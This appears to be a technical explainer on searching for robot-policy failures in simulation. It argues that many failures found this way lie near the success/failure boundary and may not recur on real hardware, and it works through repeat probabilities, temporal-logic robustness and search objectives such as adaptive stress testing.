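# Robot failures found by search in simulation: why many lie near the boundary between success and failure

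## Searching for robot failures in simulation

Failure search tests a robot by using a computer program to look through simulated situations for ones where the robot fails at its task. Engineers use it before they put a robot to work, since a crash in simulation breaks nothing and one computer can run tens of thousands of trials in a day. Some of the failures they find do not happen again when they set up the same situation on the real robot. One possible reason is that the simulator never matches reality exactly. Another, which would apply even to a perfect simulator, is that search may tend to return situations in which the robot only just fails, so that moving an object by half a millimetre or slightly increasing the friction is enough to make it succeed.

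Engineers test the robot's policy in this way. The policy is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns the robot's observations into actions. *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy that pushes pegs into holes. Fifteen times a second, it receives the position and orientation of the fingertips relative to the hole, the gripper's speed, the force on the fingertips and its own previous action, and outputs the gripper's next small movement. Other policies, called vision-language-action models, work from camera images and a written instruction.

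A scenario is one full setting of the conditions in which the policy has to work. For a pick-and-place task, *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) describes a scenario with eight parameters: the object's friction, mass, size, shape, centre-of-mass offset and position, the number of obstacles around it, and the error in the robot's joint positions. Given a scenario and a policy, the simulator sends the policy a simulated observation, moves the simulated robot according to the action the policy returns, computes the contacts and forces for the next fraction of a second, and repeats this until the robot finishes or time runs out. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) writes this process as a function, s = f(x), where x is the conditions the tester chooses and s is the resulting course of events. A failure is any course of events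 that violates a stated requirement. In Kim's task, the object must come to rest within 3 cm of its target, inside 15 seconds, without the arm touching anything else.

As a simpler example, suppose a robot has to insert a plug it is holding into a socket. The scenario is a single number, the sideways misalignment between plug and socket when the insertion begins. In use, this misalignment is normally distributed across attempts, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 mm. The policy succeeds if the misalignment is no more than 3 mm to either side and fails beyond that.

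These figures are invented but realistic in size. *OV-PEAR* (2026), which presents a system for locating unfamiliar industrial parts, shifted and tilted a USB connector by known amounts before the robot inserted it. Every insertion succeeded with errors of up to 3 mm and 1°. With shifts of 3 to 5 mm, 98% succeeded when the tilt was within 1° and 73% when it was between 1° and 3°. No insertion succeeded beyond 5 mm or 3°.

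### Why engineers search

The plug policy fails in 0.27% of attempts, about one in 370, which is too rare for trials on the real robot to reveal. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Success* that researchers can evaluate general-purpose manipulation policies on only a few hardware runs. In *Where Success Breaks*, Chen, Cao and Shou (2026) gave each policy 30 real runs per task and condition, and their tasks included a real plug and socket with about 3 mm of clearance. Thirty attempts at the plug task above would produce no failures 92% of the time (0.9973 to the power of 30). An engineer who did see a failure would still have little idea whether a large misalignment or something else had caused it.

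Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but choosing them at random can still be an inefficient way to find failures. Ten thousand simulated insertions would include about 27 failures, which is enough to work with. If the policy's limit were 5 mm instead of 3, they would almost certainly include none, because an offset that large occurs less than once in a million attempts. Stable, mature robots are in roughly this position. According to *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (2023), random sampling may need an extremely large number of runs to reveal anything about them. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* makes the same point about certification, where a test campaign can use up most of its budget on uneventful cases and leave the failure rate almost as uncertain as before.

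Engineers therefore usually guide the search with a score that measures how close a run came to failing. For two aircraft, the score might be the distance between them at their closest approach, an example from an introduction to the subject by researchers at the Stanford AI Lab. The search program picks a scenario, runs the simulator, and uses the resulting score to pick the next scenario, moving towards lower scores until one falls below the threshold that counts as failure. Corso and colleagues distinguish three aims for such a search: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure (the failing scenario with the highest probability under the assumed distribution of conditions), and estimating the total probability of failure. Optimizers can serve the first two aims, as can adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to look for likely failures. To estimate the total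 probability, engineers prefer importance sampling, in which they draw risky scenarios more often than these would occur in use, then weight the results to correct for the difference.

In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated tabletop scene by 25 numbers, which cover the positions of the objects and the lamp, the pose of the camera and some colours. An optimizer proposes eight scenes at a time, and the policy being tested attempts the task four times in each. The optimizer then shifts its proposals towards scenes that produce more failures or provoke a new kind of response in the network. However, a scene in which all four attempts fail scores zero, because Zhao and colleagues want some successful runs from which to retrain the policy. They acknowledge that this keeps the search near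 the boundary of what the policy can do.

### The failure region and its boundary

The failure region is the set of all scenarios in which the policy fails, and the failure boundary is the surface that separates it from the rest. For the plug, the failure region is every misalignment beyond 3 mm on either side, and the boundary is just two points, at −3 and +3 mm. With two conditions the boundary becomes a curve. Kim fitted one to simulated runs of a scripted pick-and-place controller, giving the friction μ at which an object of mass m (in kilograms) has an even chance of success:

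μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

A half-kilogram object needs a friction coefficient of about 0.56 and a one-kilogram object about 0.82, which makes sense for a gripper that holds things by squeezing them. The fit is rough. Given one failed and one successful run, the statistical model behind it assigns the failed run the higher risk 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Researchers can also locate a boundary without fitting a model, by changing one condition in steps and repeating the run at each step. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated manipulation tasks. In one task, the robot has to adjust a bottle. Its success rate fell from 100% to 0% as the bottle's starting angle went from −60° to −80°, so the boundary lies between those angles.

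Papers on failure search often call this surface the decision boundary, which is easy to confuse with a classifier's decision boundary. An image classifier's decision boundary is where its label changes, and it depends only on the network. The failure boundary depends on both the policy and the physics of a whole run, which may involve hundreds of actions. If an engineer fits the gripper with softer pads, the failure boundary moves even though the network hasn't changed. A classifier can be used to estimate the failure boundary, as Kim's fitted model does, but the estimate is inaccurate wherever the classifier fits poorly.

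The failure boundary also doesn't have to lie where the policy switches from one action to another. Suppose the plug policy pushes straight in when the misalignment is below 1 mm, and otherwise first slides the plug sideways to feel for the socket. Nothing fails at 1 mm, because both actions work there. The policy may make practically the same movements at 2.9 mm and 3.1 mm, but the tip of the plug drops into the opening at 2.9 mm and catches on the rim at 3.1 mm. The two boundaries coincide only where switching actions is itself the mistake.

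Many policies are partly random. Those that Chen and colleagues study refine random noise into an action in several steps, so the same scenario can succeed on one run and fail on the next. For such policies, each scenario has a failure probability, the share of repeated runs that fail, and the failure region consists of the scenarios where this share exceeds a stated rate. Kim sets the rate at 50%. Chen and colleagues use the probability of still succeeding from a given moment within a run, and they tried cut-offs of 50%, 35% and 20%. The choice matters most where the failure probability rises slowly. The USB insertions at 3 to 5 mm and 1° to 3° failed 27% of the time, so they lie outside the failure region at a rate of 50% but inside it at 20%. For the bottle, the choice can shift the boundary by at most 20 degrees. Using few runs also makes the boundary less certain, because a scenario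 that fails half the time has a one in sixteen chance of failing four runs out of four.

When Ma and colleagues moved their policy to a real arm, they removed its randomness by having it use the average of its action distribution instead of sampling from it. Outcomes on hardware were still mixed. With the position of the hole misjudged by 2 to 3 mm, the policy succeeded in 11 of 15 trials when it had force feedback, and a version without it succeeded in 7 of 15. Part of this variation presumably comes from the position errors, which differed in size and direction from trial to trial, and part from conditions that nobody had specified. The plug example leaves out these complications, since its policy is not random and its boundary is sharp.

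### The argument

Suppose a search on the plug task returns a failure at a misalignment of 3.1 mm, and an engineer wants to see it on the real robot. She sets the misalignment to 3.1 mm, but her setup adds a random error, called the replay error, with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. *OV-PEAR* lists some of its sources: the connector shifts in the gripper after the grasp, the calibration between camera and arm leaves some error, and the arm does not return to exactly the same place each time. In this trial the true misalignment is 2.8 mm, and the plug goes in.

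The simulator was right in this case, despite the successful replay. The real policy also fails beyond 3 mm, about once in 370 attempts. Simulator bias, a systematic difference between simulation and reality, could also have produced the successful replay, for example if the boundary were at 3.5 mm in reality and 3 mm in simulation. A single run cannot distinguish a biased simulator from an accurate one.

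The general argument runs as follows:

1. Search returns scenarios close to the failure boundary.
2. A physical replay misses the specified conditions by a comparable amount.
3. Crossing the boundary changes the outcome.

Therefore, many of the failures that search finds will not happen again in a replay, even where the weakness is real.

The conclusion applies to "many" failures and not "all" because the replay error can also push a scenario deeper into the failure region, where the robot still fails. For a policy without randomness, crossing the boundary changes the outcome by definition, but for a random policy it only changes the odds, sharply in the case of the bottle and much less where success fades gradually. A laboratory can measure the size of the replay error, but that size means little without knowing how far the failure is from the boundary. An error of 0.5 mm is large for a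 failure 0.1 mm past the boundary and small for one 2 mm past it. How to measure that distance when a scenario mixes millimetres, degrees and friction coefficients is a separate question.

Most of the dispute is about whether search returns scenarios close to the boundary. The first main challenge is that some failure regions are broad, so a typical scenario inside them lies much further from the boundary than the replay error. Kim reports four "danger zones" in which two different robot arms both succeeded less than 40% of the time. The second challenge is that engineers choose what the search rewards. As Corso and colleagues note, a common kind of score measures how much a run violated the requirement as well as whether it did, so a search can favor failures with a wide margin.

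## How far past the boundary a failure lies, and how likely it is to repeat

The boundary distance d of a failing scenario is the smallest change in conditions that would make it succeed. For the plug that failed at a misalignment of 3.1 mm, d is 0.1 mm. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) call this kind of distance depth, which they define generally as the shortest distance from a point in a set to any point outside it. Here, the set is the failure region.

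One system can have failures far past the boundary and others just past it. *Learning Non-robustness using Simulation-based Testing* (Jodat, Nejati and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from office networking. When traffic fills 95% of the bandwidth, the connection is poor, and reducing the traffic slightly doesn't help. At some other loads, a small fluctuation is enough to turn a good connection into a bad one.

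Severity is how badly the outcome violates the requirement. It differs from boundary distance, though the two are easy to confuse because a severe failure looks hard to undo. Suppose a humanoid robot can step over a door sill 20 mm high, but at 21 mm its toe catches and it falls flat. The failure is about as severe as it could be, but the boundary distance d is at most 1 mm.

Kim's pick-and-place task has a tolerance of 3 cm. Suppose a policy misjudges the position of shiny cups and sets them down 4 cm from the target, wherever they start within a circle 20 cm across. The failure is mild, because the policy misses the requirement by only 1 cm. But for a cup that starts in the middle of the circle, d is 10 cm. The value of d depends on which conditions the scenario includes. If it also included the camera's position, and moving the camera by 1 cm fixed the error, d would be no more than 1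 cm.

The repeat probability is the chance that a failure found in simulation happens again in one replay, given the replay error and any simulator bias. It depends on the shape of the failure region and on how d, the failure's distance past the boundary, compares with the replay error, but not directly on how severe the failure is.

### A flat boundary

Suppose the simulator is accurate, the failure boundary is flat, and the replay error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ. A failure at a distance d past the boundary ends up, on replay, at a distance d + e, where e is the error. The robot fails again if d + e is above zero, so

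repeat probability = P(e > −d) = Φ(d/τ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

In the plug example, τ is 0.5 mm. A failure at 3.0 mm, exactly on the boundary, has a repeat probability of 0.50. The probability rises to 0.84 at 3.5 mm and 0.98 at 4.0 mm. It is only 0.58 for the failure at 3.1 mm, so the successful replay was not very surprising.

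Unbiased error at a flat boundary therefore never lowers a failure's chance of repeating below one half, because the error is as likely to move the plug deeper into the failure region as out of it. Suppose an engineer replays 20 different failures and only 3 repeat. Even if all 20 lay exactly on a flat boundary, the chance of 3 or fewer repeating would be about one in 800, so closeness to the boundary is probably not the only reason so few repeated.

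One candidate is replay error that stays the same from trial to trial. The calculation assumes that the error is independent in each replay. But an error in the calibration between camera and arm persists until someone recalibrates, so it can push all 20 replays in the same direction.

The formula also works for scenarios that mix millimetres, degrees and friction coefficients. The engineer divides each condition by the standard deviation of its own replay error, so a distance of 2 means twice the typical error in any unit. If the errors are independent, the repeat probability at a flat boundary is then Φ(d), where d is the scaled distance to the boundary. Suppose each degree of tilt reduces the misalignment the plug tolerates by 1 mm, and the replay errors have standard deviations of 0.5 mm and 0.5°. At a tilt of 1° the limit is 2 mm, so a failure at 3 mm and 1° is 1 mm past it. The two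 errors combine to √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 mm, which makes d equal to 1/0.71 = 1.41 and the repeat probability 92%. If the engineer could set the tilt exactly, the probability would be 98%.

A failure very close to the boundary can therefore still repeat reliably when the laboratory controls that condition well. The humanoid would fall over the 21 mm sill nearly every time if the boundary were at a sill height of 20.5 mm and the setup, including the robot's own steps, varied by only a tenth of a millimetre.

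### What pushes the figure below one half

Simulator bias can change how likely a failure is to repeat on the real robot. Suppose the simulated robot tolerates a misalignment of 3.0 mm, the real one tolerates 3.5 mm, and the replay error is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. A failure found at 3.0 mm then repeats only when the replay error adds more than 0.5 mm of misalignment, which happens 16% of the time. In general, a failure found a distance d past the simulated boundary repeats with probability Φ((d − b)/τ), where b is how far the real boundary lies beyond the simulated one and τ is the standard deviation of the replay error. If the real robot tolerated only 2.5 mm, the same failure would repeat 84% of the time, but the simulator would miss the failures between 2.5 and 3.0 mm.

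A simulator can have such a bias and still predict the robot's success rate perfectly. The 2025 survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* defines the performance gap as the absolute difference between a policy's expected performance in simulation and in reality. Suppose the simulated plug fails only when it is more than 2.78 mm too far left, and the real plug only when it is more than 2.78 mm too far right. Both fail in 0.27% of attempts, so the performance gap is zero, but practically none of the simulated failures will repeat on the real robot.

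The chance that a failure repeats also depends on the shape of the failure region. Suppose a grasp fails only if an object is heavy, slippery and off-centre at the same time, each beyond its own threshold. At the corner of the region, where all three thresholds meet, each condition has an even chance of falling back below its threshold in the replay. If the errors are independent, the failure repeats 12.5% of the time. For k conditions the probability is (1/2)^k, so with two it would be 25%. If any one of the three conditions were enough to cause a failure, the same scenario would fail again 87.5% of the time.

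A failure can also be unlikely to repeat because the failure region is thin. Suppose the plug policy has learned to back off and try again when the misalignment exceeds 3.5 mm. On one side of the socket, it then fails only between 3.0 and 3.5 mm, a strip as wide as τ. Even a failure at the centre of the strip repeats only 38% of the time, because the error can move the plug out of the strip in either direction.

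The table gives repeat probabilities for failures at several boundary distances, measured in replay errors.

| Failure region | d = 0 | d = 0.5τ | d = τ | d = 2τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary | 50% | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| Flat boundary, with the real one τ further out | 16% | 31% | 50% | 84% |
| Three conditions needed at once, each past its threshold by d | 13% | 33% | 60% | 93% |
| Centre of a strip of width 2d | 0% | 38% | 68% | 95% |
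| Centre of a ball of radius d, eight conditions | 0% | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 14% |

A boundary distance of d guarantees that every scenario closer than d to the failure also fails, but scenarios further away may succeed. In the worst case they all do, and the failure region is a ball of radius d. In a scenario with eight conditions, as in Kim's task, small errors in each condition then add up to a large one, which usually carries the replay outside the ball. So a boundary distance that makes a failure almost certain to repeat when the boundary is flat can give little assurance that it will repeat when many conditions are uncertain.

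Many tolerances have a shape that makes failures more likely to repeat. If the successful scenarios form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them passes only through other successes, the repeat probability is at least as high as at a flat boundary. The USB connector from the first section may come close to this, since it went in when shift and tilt were both small and failed when either was large. If the failure region is convex instead, as with the strip and the ball, the repeat probability is at most the flat-boundary figure.

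Randomness in the policy can also bring the repeat probability below one half, even if the replay is exact, because a search may record a failure in a scenario where the policy usually succeeds. Among the USB insertions with a 27% failure rate, for example, a failure would happen again in only about one replay in four. With a random policy, the repeat probability is the average failure probability over all the scenarios that the replay might set up.

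### Scoring a violation with temporal logic

When a search program runs a scenario, the distance to the boundary is unknown, so the program usually uses a severity score. A common score is the robustness value, which comes from temporal logic, a notation for requirements on signals that change over time.

The calculation starts from simple inequalities. At each moment, an inequality's value is the margin by which it holds, or the shortfall as a negative number if it doesn't hold. The program takes the smaller value for "A and B" and the larger for "A or B". It takes the smallest value over the run for "always" and the largest for "eventually". Suppose the plug must eventually reach a depth of 10 mm, and the contact force must always stay below 20 N. If the plug gets no deeper than 7 mm and the force peaks at 12 N, the two parts have values of −3 and 8, so the run scores −3.

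If the force had peaked at 45 N, the run would have scored −25 whatever the depth. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large magnitudes can dominate the robustness value in this way. Dividing each variable by its range would help, but engineers may not know the ranges in advance.

Fainekos and Pappas relate the robustness value to a distance between traces, where a trace is the record of how positions, speeds and forces changed during a run. The distance between two traces is the largest difference between them at any one moment. They prove that if this distance is less than the size of the first trace's robustness value, both traces pass or both fail. The value is safe to rely on because it never overstates the true margin, but it can understate it. In one of their examples, a signal stays at 0 and is required at every moment to lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1.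 The signal could move by almost 2 in either direction without breaking the requirement, but its robustness value is only 1.

If the real trace always stays within ε of the simulated one, their robustness values also differ by at most ε, because taking the smallest or largest of several values cannot magnify the differences between the traces. So if the simulated run scored below −ε, the real run must score below zero and fail too. For example, the shiny cup came to rest 4 cm from its target in simulation, 1 cm outside the limit. If the real cup is never more than 0.5 cm from its simulated position, it will end up at least 3.5 cm from the target, which is still a failure.

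This reasoning does not depend on a flat boundary or normally distributed errors. It also covers simulator bias, as long as ε is large enough to include the effects of both bias and replay error.

The robustness value still measures severity rather than boundary distance. How strongly the conditions affect the trace determines how the two are related. If changing the conditions by one unit changes the trace by at most L units, undoing a violation of size v takes a change of at least v/L. For the cup, moving the starting point hardly affects where it ends up relative to the target, so L is small and even a mild violation has a large boundary distance. For the humanoid, one millimetre of sill height changes the height of the head by more than a metre, so L is above 1,000. The guaranteed minimum boundary distance is then less than a millimetre, even for a violation of a full metre.

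Comparing traces moment by moment exaggerates their difference when the real robot runs slightly late. A gripper moving at 50 cm/s with a delay of 0.1 s is 5 cm from its simulated position, even if it follows the same path. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu, 2015) therefore allows the timeline of one trace to stretch or shrink before comparing the two. The distance is the larger of the time shift and the remaining difference in values, under the stretching that makes this distance smallest.

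If one trace meets a requirement, any trace within a distance δ of it provably meets a loosened version. For example, a time window from a to b seconds becomes a − 2δ to b + 2δ. So if a simulated run violates even the loosened requirement, any run within δ of it must also fail. If the plug has to be in within 15 seconds and δ is 0.5, the failure is certain to recur only if the simulated plug is still out after 16 seconds, with a similar allowance for depth.

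### Finding a bound on the trace difference

The guarantee depends on the value of ε, which nobody can derive from first principles for a physical robot. Deshmukh and colleagues explain that proving two systems stay close requires full knowledge of the dynamics of both, which engineers don't have for a physical component. They also found that even simulations can differ from each other. When they compared models that differed only in the numerical method for solving their equations, the results diverged enough to break a requirement on how quickly the system settles.

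Testing can look for large differences instead. In *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014) run a model and its implementation from the same starting conditions with the same inputs, and use an optimizer to search for a pair of runs that differ too much. They describe this as a best-effort method with probabilistic guarantees, so failing to find such a pair does not prove that none exists.

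Another option is to accept a bound that holds only most of the time. In *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023) take k pairs of runs, measure the distance between the traces in each pair, and sort the distances from smallest to largest. To cover a new pair with probability 1 − q, they use the distance at position (k + 1)(1 − q) in the list, rounded up. For a simple simulated car, the 95% bound was 0.78 with 50 pairs and 0.71 with 3,000. By their transfer theorem, if simulated runs violate a requirement by more than ε at least 95% of the time, and the traces stay within ε of each other at least 95% of the time, then real runs fail at least 90% of the time, because the two chances of an exception, each at most 5%, add up to at most 10%.

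This works less well for the failures that a search returns, because they are rare. The plug policy fails in 0.27% of attempts, so a bound that covers 95% of ordinary attempts could be wrong for all of those failures. To reduce the exceptions to 0.27%, the engineer would need at least 370 paired runs on hardware, and even then the exceptions and the failures could be the same attempts. If she ran the pairs at the failing scenario itself, 19 would be enough for a 95% bound, but by then she would already have seen how often the failure repeats. Qin and colleagues also give a stricter definition that covers the worst scenario as well as typical ones. Their method for estimating it assumes that the distance between traces changes at a limited rate as the conditions change.

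In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured a bound on hardware, using wheeled robots and a four-legged robot. They modelled both as a unicycle, which can only drive forwards and turn. Their method samples starting states and commands at random and takes the largest gap between model and robot as the bound. By their formula, 300 samples give 95% confidence that the bound holds for 99% of such samples. The controllers they verified with this bound worked on both kinds of robot without further tuning. However, the bound covers a single time step, which for the four-legged robot lasted a tenth of a second. A 15-second run has 150 steps, so a bound that can fail 1% of the time at each step guarantees nothing about the whole run.

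More recent work on certified bounds also uses simple systems and compares a mathematical model with a detailed simulator, not with a real robot. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) demonstrates its method on a pendulum and a small wheeled robot. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a probabilistic bound for simulators that include random effects.

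Measured differences can also be too large to be useful. In a driving test in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), traces differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while the simulated violations were under 0.6 metres.

Contact makes a useful bound even harder to obtain. The plug drops 10 mm into the socket at a misalignment of 2.9 mm but stays on the rim at 3.1 mm. Near the boundary, the real trace can therefore differ from the simulated one by the full 10 mm, so ε must be at least that large. The largest possible failure, in which the plug never enters the socket, misses the required depth by only 10 mm, so the guarantee never applies in this example.

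The guarantee also does not cover a failure that a replay might undo. If a replay could succeed, its trace must differ from the simulated failure by at least the size of the violation, so no valid ε can be smaller than the violation. The guarantee can therefore cover only failures too large for replay error and the simulator's bias to undo.

An engineer who has no usable ε can still estimate the repeat probability in simulation. She draws several hundred replay errors at random, adds each one to the failing scenario, reruns the simulator and counts the failures. With 400 reruns, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points. This method accounts for corners, strips and randomness in the policy without requiring her to work out the shape of the failure region. It can't detect simulator bias, because every rerun uses the same simulator.

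## Search objectives that stop at the edge of the failure region

The search program's objective and stopping rule largely determine how far past the boundary a failure lies. Four common objectives lead the search to the boundary: stopping at the first violation, finding the smallest perturbation that causes a failure, finding the most likely failure, and sampling the boundary on purpose.

### Stopping at the first violation

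*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) sets out the classic search loop, which stops as soon as a run has a negative robustness value or the simulation budget runs out. *ARCH-COMP 2026* (Khandait et al., 2026), the report of a yearly competition between search programs of this kind, still describes stopping at the first violating input as typical.

The resulting violations can be tiny. In an example from *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds, and the failing run reaches 120.21. *Results on the Falsification Benchmarks* (Dokhanchi et al., 2018) shows a powertrain failure with a robustness value of −0.00006. Both figures measure severity, but the car's boundary distance is probably small too, because easing off the accelerator slightly lowers the speed by a small amount.

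A search that stops at its first failure reliably ends near the boundary only when it approaches from the successful side in small steps, because it can then overshoot by at most one step. If a program instead drew misalignments at random between 0 and 10 mm, its first failure could lie anywhere from 3 to 10 mm, on average 3.5 mm past the boundary. For the stepping search, if every overshoot up to one step is equally likely and the replay error is again 0.5 mm, failures repeat on average 58% of the time with 0.2 mm steps and 90% with 2 mm steps.

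Search programs set their step size to find failures quickly, without regard to the replay error. Corso and colleagues describe simulated annealing, a random walk that usually moves to lower-scoring scenarios but occasionally accepts a higher-scoring one to avoid getting stuck. It returns the first failure it finds. The program commonly draws its steps from a normal distribution and adjusts the distribution's width according to how many recent proposals it accepted. Another version picks a random direction, calculates how far it can go without leaving the permitted range, and draws a step from that interval. Such a step can land deep in the failure region.

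### The smallest and the most likely failure

*Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) defines the minimal-perturbation objective as finding the smallest deviation from normal conditions that makes the system violate its requirement. The smallest such deviation is also the most likely if the conditions are independent and normally distributed, and the engineer measures each in units of its own standard deviation. The probability density then depends only on the distance from the mean and falls as that distance grows.

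Structural engineers have used this equivalence for decades. *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem* (2023) defines the Hasofer-Lind reliability index β as the shortest distance from the mean to the failure surface, in standard deviations. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) gives the failure probability as about Φ(−β) if the surface is nearly flat.

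The plug has a β of 3, so the formula gives 0.135%, which is half the true figure because it leaves out the second boundary point at −3 mm. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) states that the method loses accuracy when there are several such points or the surface curves strongly. In one of its examples, where neither problem is severe, a β of 2.74 gives a failure probability of 0.307%, compared with 0.287% from ten million random samples.

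### Why the best failure lies on the boundary

Let x₀ be the normal conditions, and let q(x) measure how abnormal a scenario x is, for example by its distance from x₀ or its improbability. The search looks for the failing scenario with the lowest q. Assume that the policy succeeds at x₀, that conditions vary continuously, and that q falls steadily along the straight line from any failing scenario to x₀.

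The best failure must have a boundary distance of zero. If that distance were some d greater than zero, every scenario less than d away from the failure would also fail. One of these scenarios lies d/2 away on the line towards x₀ and has a lower q, so it would be a better failure, which is a contradiction.

The number of conditions, the shape of the failure region and the physics of the task play no part in the proof. It also covers a search that settles on a local optimum, meaning a failure better than all others nearby, because the improving step can be as short as one likes. (Strictly speaking, the plug has no best failure, since it still succeeds at exactly 3 mm, but a search can get as close to 3 mm as the computer's precision allows.)

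The smallest failure also has a limited chance of repeating. Every scenario closer to normal succeeds, so these scenarios form a ball of successes with the smallest failure on its surface. If replay errors move the scenario into this ball, the robot succeeds. When only one condition varies, as for the plug, the failure repeats at most about 50% of the time. With eight conditions, a β of 3 and replay errors half as large as the normal variation in each condition, the limit is about 72%, reached only if every scenario outside the ball fails. These limits assume an accurate simulator and a policy without randomness.

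### When the proof breaks down

If the policy already fails under normal conditions, the smallest perturbation that causes failure is zero, and the failure can lie anywhere in the failure region. For example, with the policy that misjudges shiny cups, if the cup normally starts at the centre of the 20 cm circle, the search returns the centre, which is 10 cm from the boundary.

The most likely failure can also lie well inside the failure region if the distribution of conditions has a second peak there. Suppose a worn fixture handles 2% of the plugs and shifts them by 5 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. The probability density at 5 mm is nearly four times that at 3 mm, so the most likely failure is 2 mm past the boundary and practically certain to repeat. A search for the smallest perturbation would still return 3 mm. The result of a search for the most likely failure therefore depends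 on how well the engineer has modelled the conditions in use, since a single bell curve fitted to all the plugs would not include the second peak.

Some conditions, such as the type of connector or the number of obstacles, change only in discrete steps. If the policy fails with every connector of a new type, the smallest change that causes failure is to swap the connector and leave the misalignment at zero. No small change in misalignment, friction or timing will then make the robot succeed.

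With a random policy, the search can also return a scenario well outside the failure region. Suppose the policy fails in 1% of runs at a misalignment of 1 mm. A search that makes 1,000 runs there will record about ten failures, and all of them will score better than a failure at 3 mm because 1 mm is closer to normal. The search then returns a 1 mm scenario, even though the robot would fail in only about 1% of repeat runs. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) avoid this by requiring the search to control all the randomness in the simulation, so that it can count an unlucky random draw as an improbable disturbance.

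### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning program chooses a disturbance at every time step, such as a gust of wind or an error in a sensor reading, and learns from the rewards it receives. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, define the reward by three cases:

- If the system fails, the run ends with a reward of 0.
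- If time runs out without a failure, the reward is a large negative number, which can include an extra penalty for how far the run was from failing.
- At every other time step, the reward is negative by an amount that grows with the improbability of the disturbance.

Koren and Kochenderfer apply this to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The program controls the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors for up to 50 time steps. The penalty for a run without a collision is 100,000, plus 10,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian. Each disturbance adds a penalty equal to its Mahalanobis distance, roughly the number of standard deviations by which it differs from a typical one. Fifty disturbances of three standard deviations each would add only 150, so practically any collision scores better than any miss.

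Once the program has found a collision, it can improve its score only by making the disturbances more ordinary. If it weakens all of them by 1%, the total penalty falls by about 1%, and the weaker version scores better as long as it still ends in a collision. So at the optimum, weakening the disturbances slightly more must prevent the collision.

The search gets no extra reward for a worse collision, because the run ends at first contact. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) apply the method to an aircraft collision avoidance system in *Adaptive Stress Testing* and write, "We do not distinguish between varying degrees of a failure." They count it as a failure when two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, so passing at 499 feet earns the same reward as colliding head-on.

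The penalty for not failing has to be large. Suppose the plug search scored each failure 0 and deducted one point from a success for every millimetre it fell short of the boundary, then subtracted half the squared misalignment from either score as a penalty for improbability. A failure just past 3 mm would score about −4.5. A success at 1 mm would score −2.5, losing 2 for the shortfall and 0.5 for improbability, so the search would return a scenario in which the plug goes in. Lee and colleagues therefore require a sufficiently large gap between the reward for a failure and the penalty for a miss.

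The search used on the aircraft system cannot move gradually toward the boundary. The simulator's internal state is hidden, so the program controls it only by choosing seeds for the random number generator. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the program cannot make a disturbance slightly weaker. Instead, it tries many sequences of seeds and returns the best one it finds. The optimum may still lie near the boundary, but how close the search gets depends on how many sequences it tries.

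### The piecewise score and the penalty score

A general-purpose optimizer needs a single score that covers both successes and failures. Corso and colleagues give a piecewise score to minimize, in which a success gets its ordinary safety score and a failure gets minus its probability. For the plug, let the safety score be 3 minus the misalignment in millimeters, so that it reaches zero at 3 mm. Just past that boundary the score is −0.0044, and by 4 mm it has risen to −0.0001, so the minimum is at the boundary.

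The differences among failures are so small that an optimizer could easily miss them, and they would be far smaller for a long sequence of disturbances. This may be one reason why, as the Stanford AI Lab introduction notes, a penalty score can be easier to optimize in practice. It is the safety score minus λ times the probability everywhere, and the engineer chooses the weight λ.

The penalty score's optimum can lie away from the boundary, and in the plug example no value of λ puts it at the boundary. Beyond 3 mm, the plug's safety score continues to fall by one point per millimetre, while the probability is already close to zero and can hardly fall further. If the search may go up to 10 mm and λ is below about 25, the best scenario is at 10 mm, as deep in the failure region as the search can go. With a larger λ, the best scenario is close to 0 mm, where the plug goes in.

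Using the logarithm of the probability makes the trade-off more gradual. The optimum is then at 1/λ mm, so a λ of 0.2 gives 5 mm and a λ of 0.5 gives 2 mm, which is a success. Depending on which score the program used, an engineer who reports "the most likely failure" may have found a failure considerably deeper in the failure region than that. The penalty score partly rewards severity, as do the objectives that deliberately look for failures with a margin.

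### Why an unfinished search can return a deeper failure

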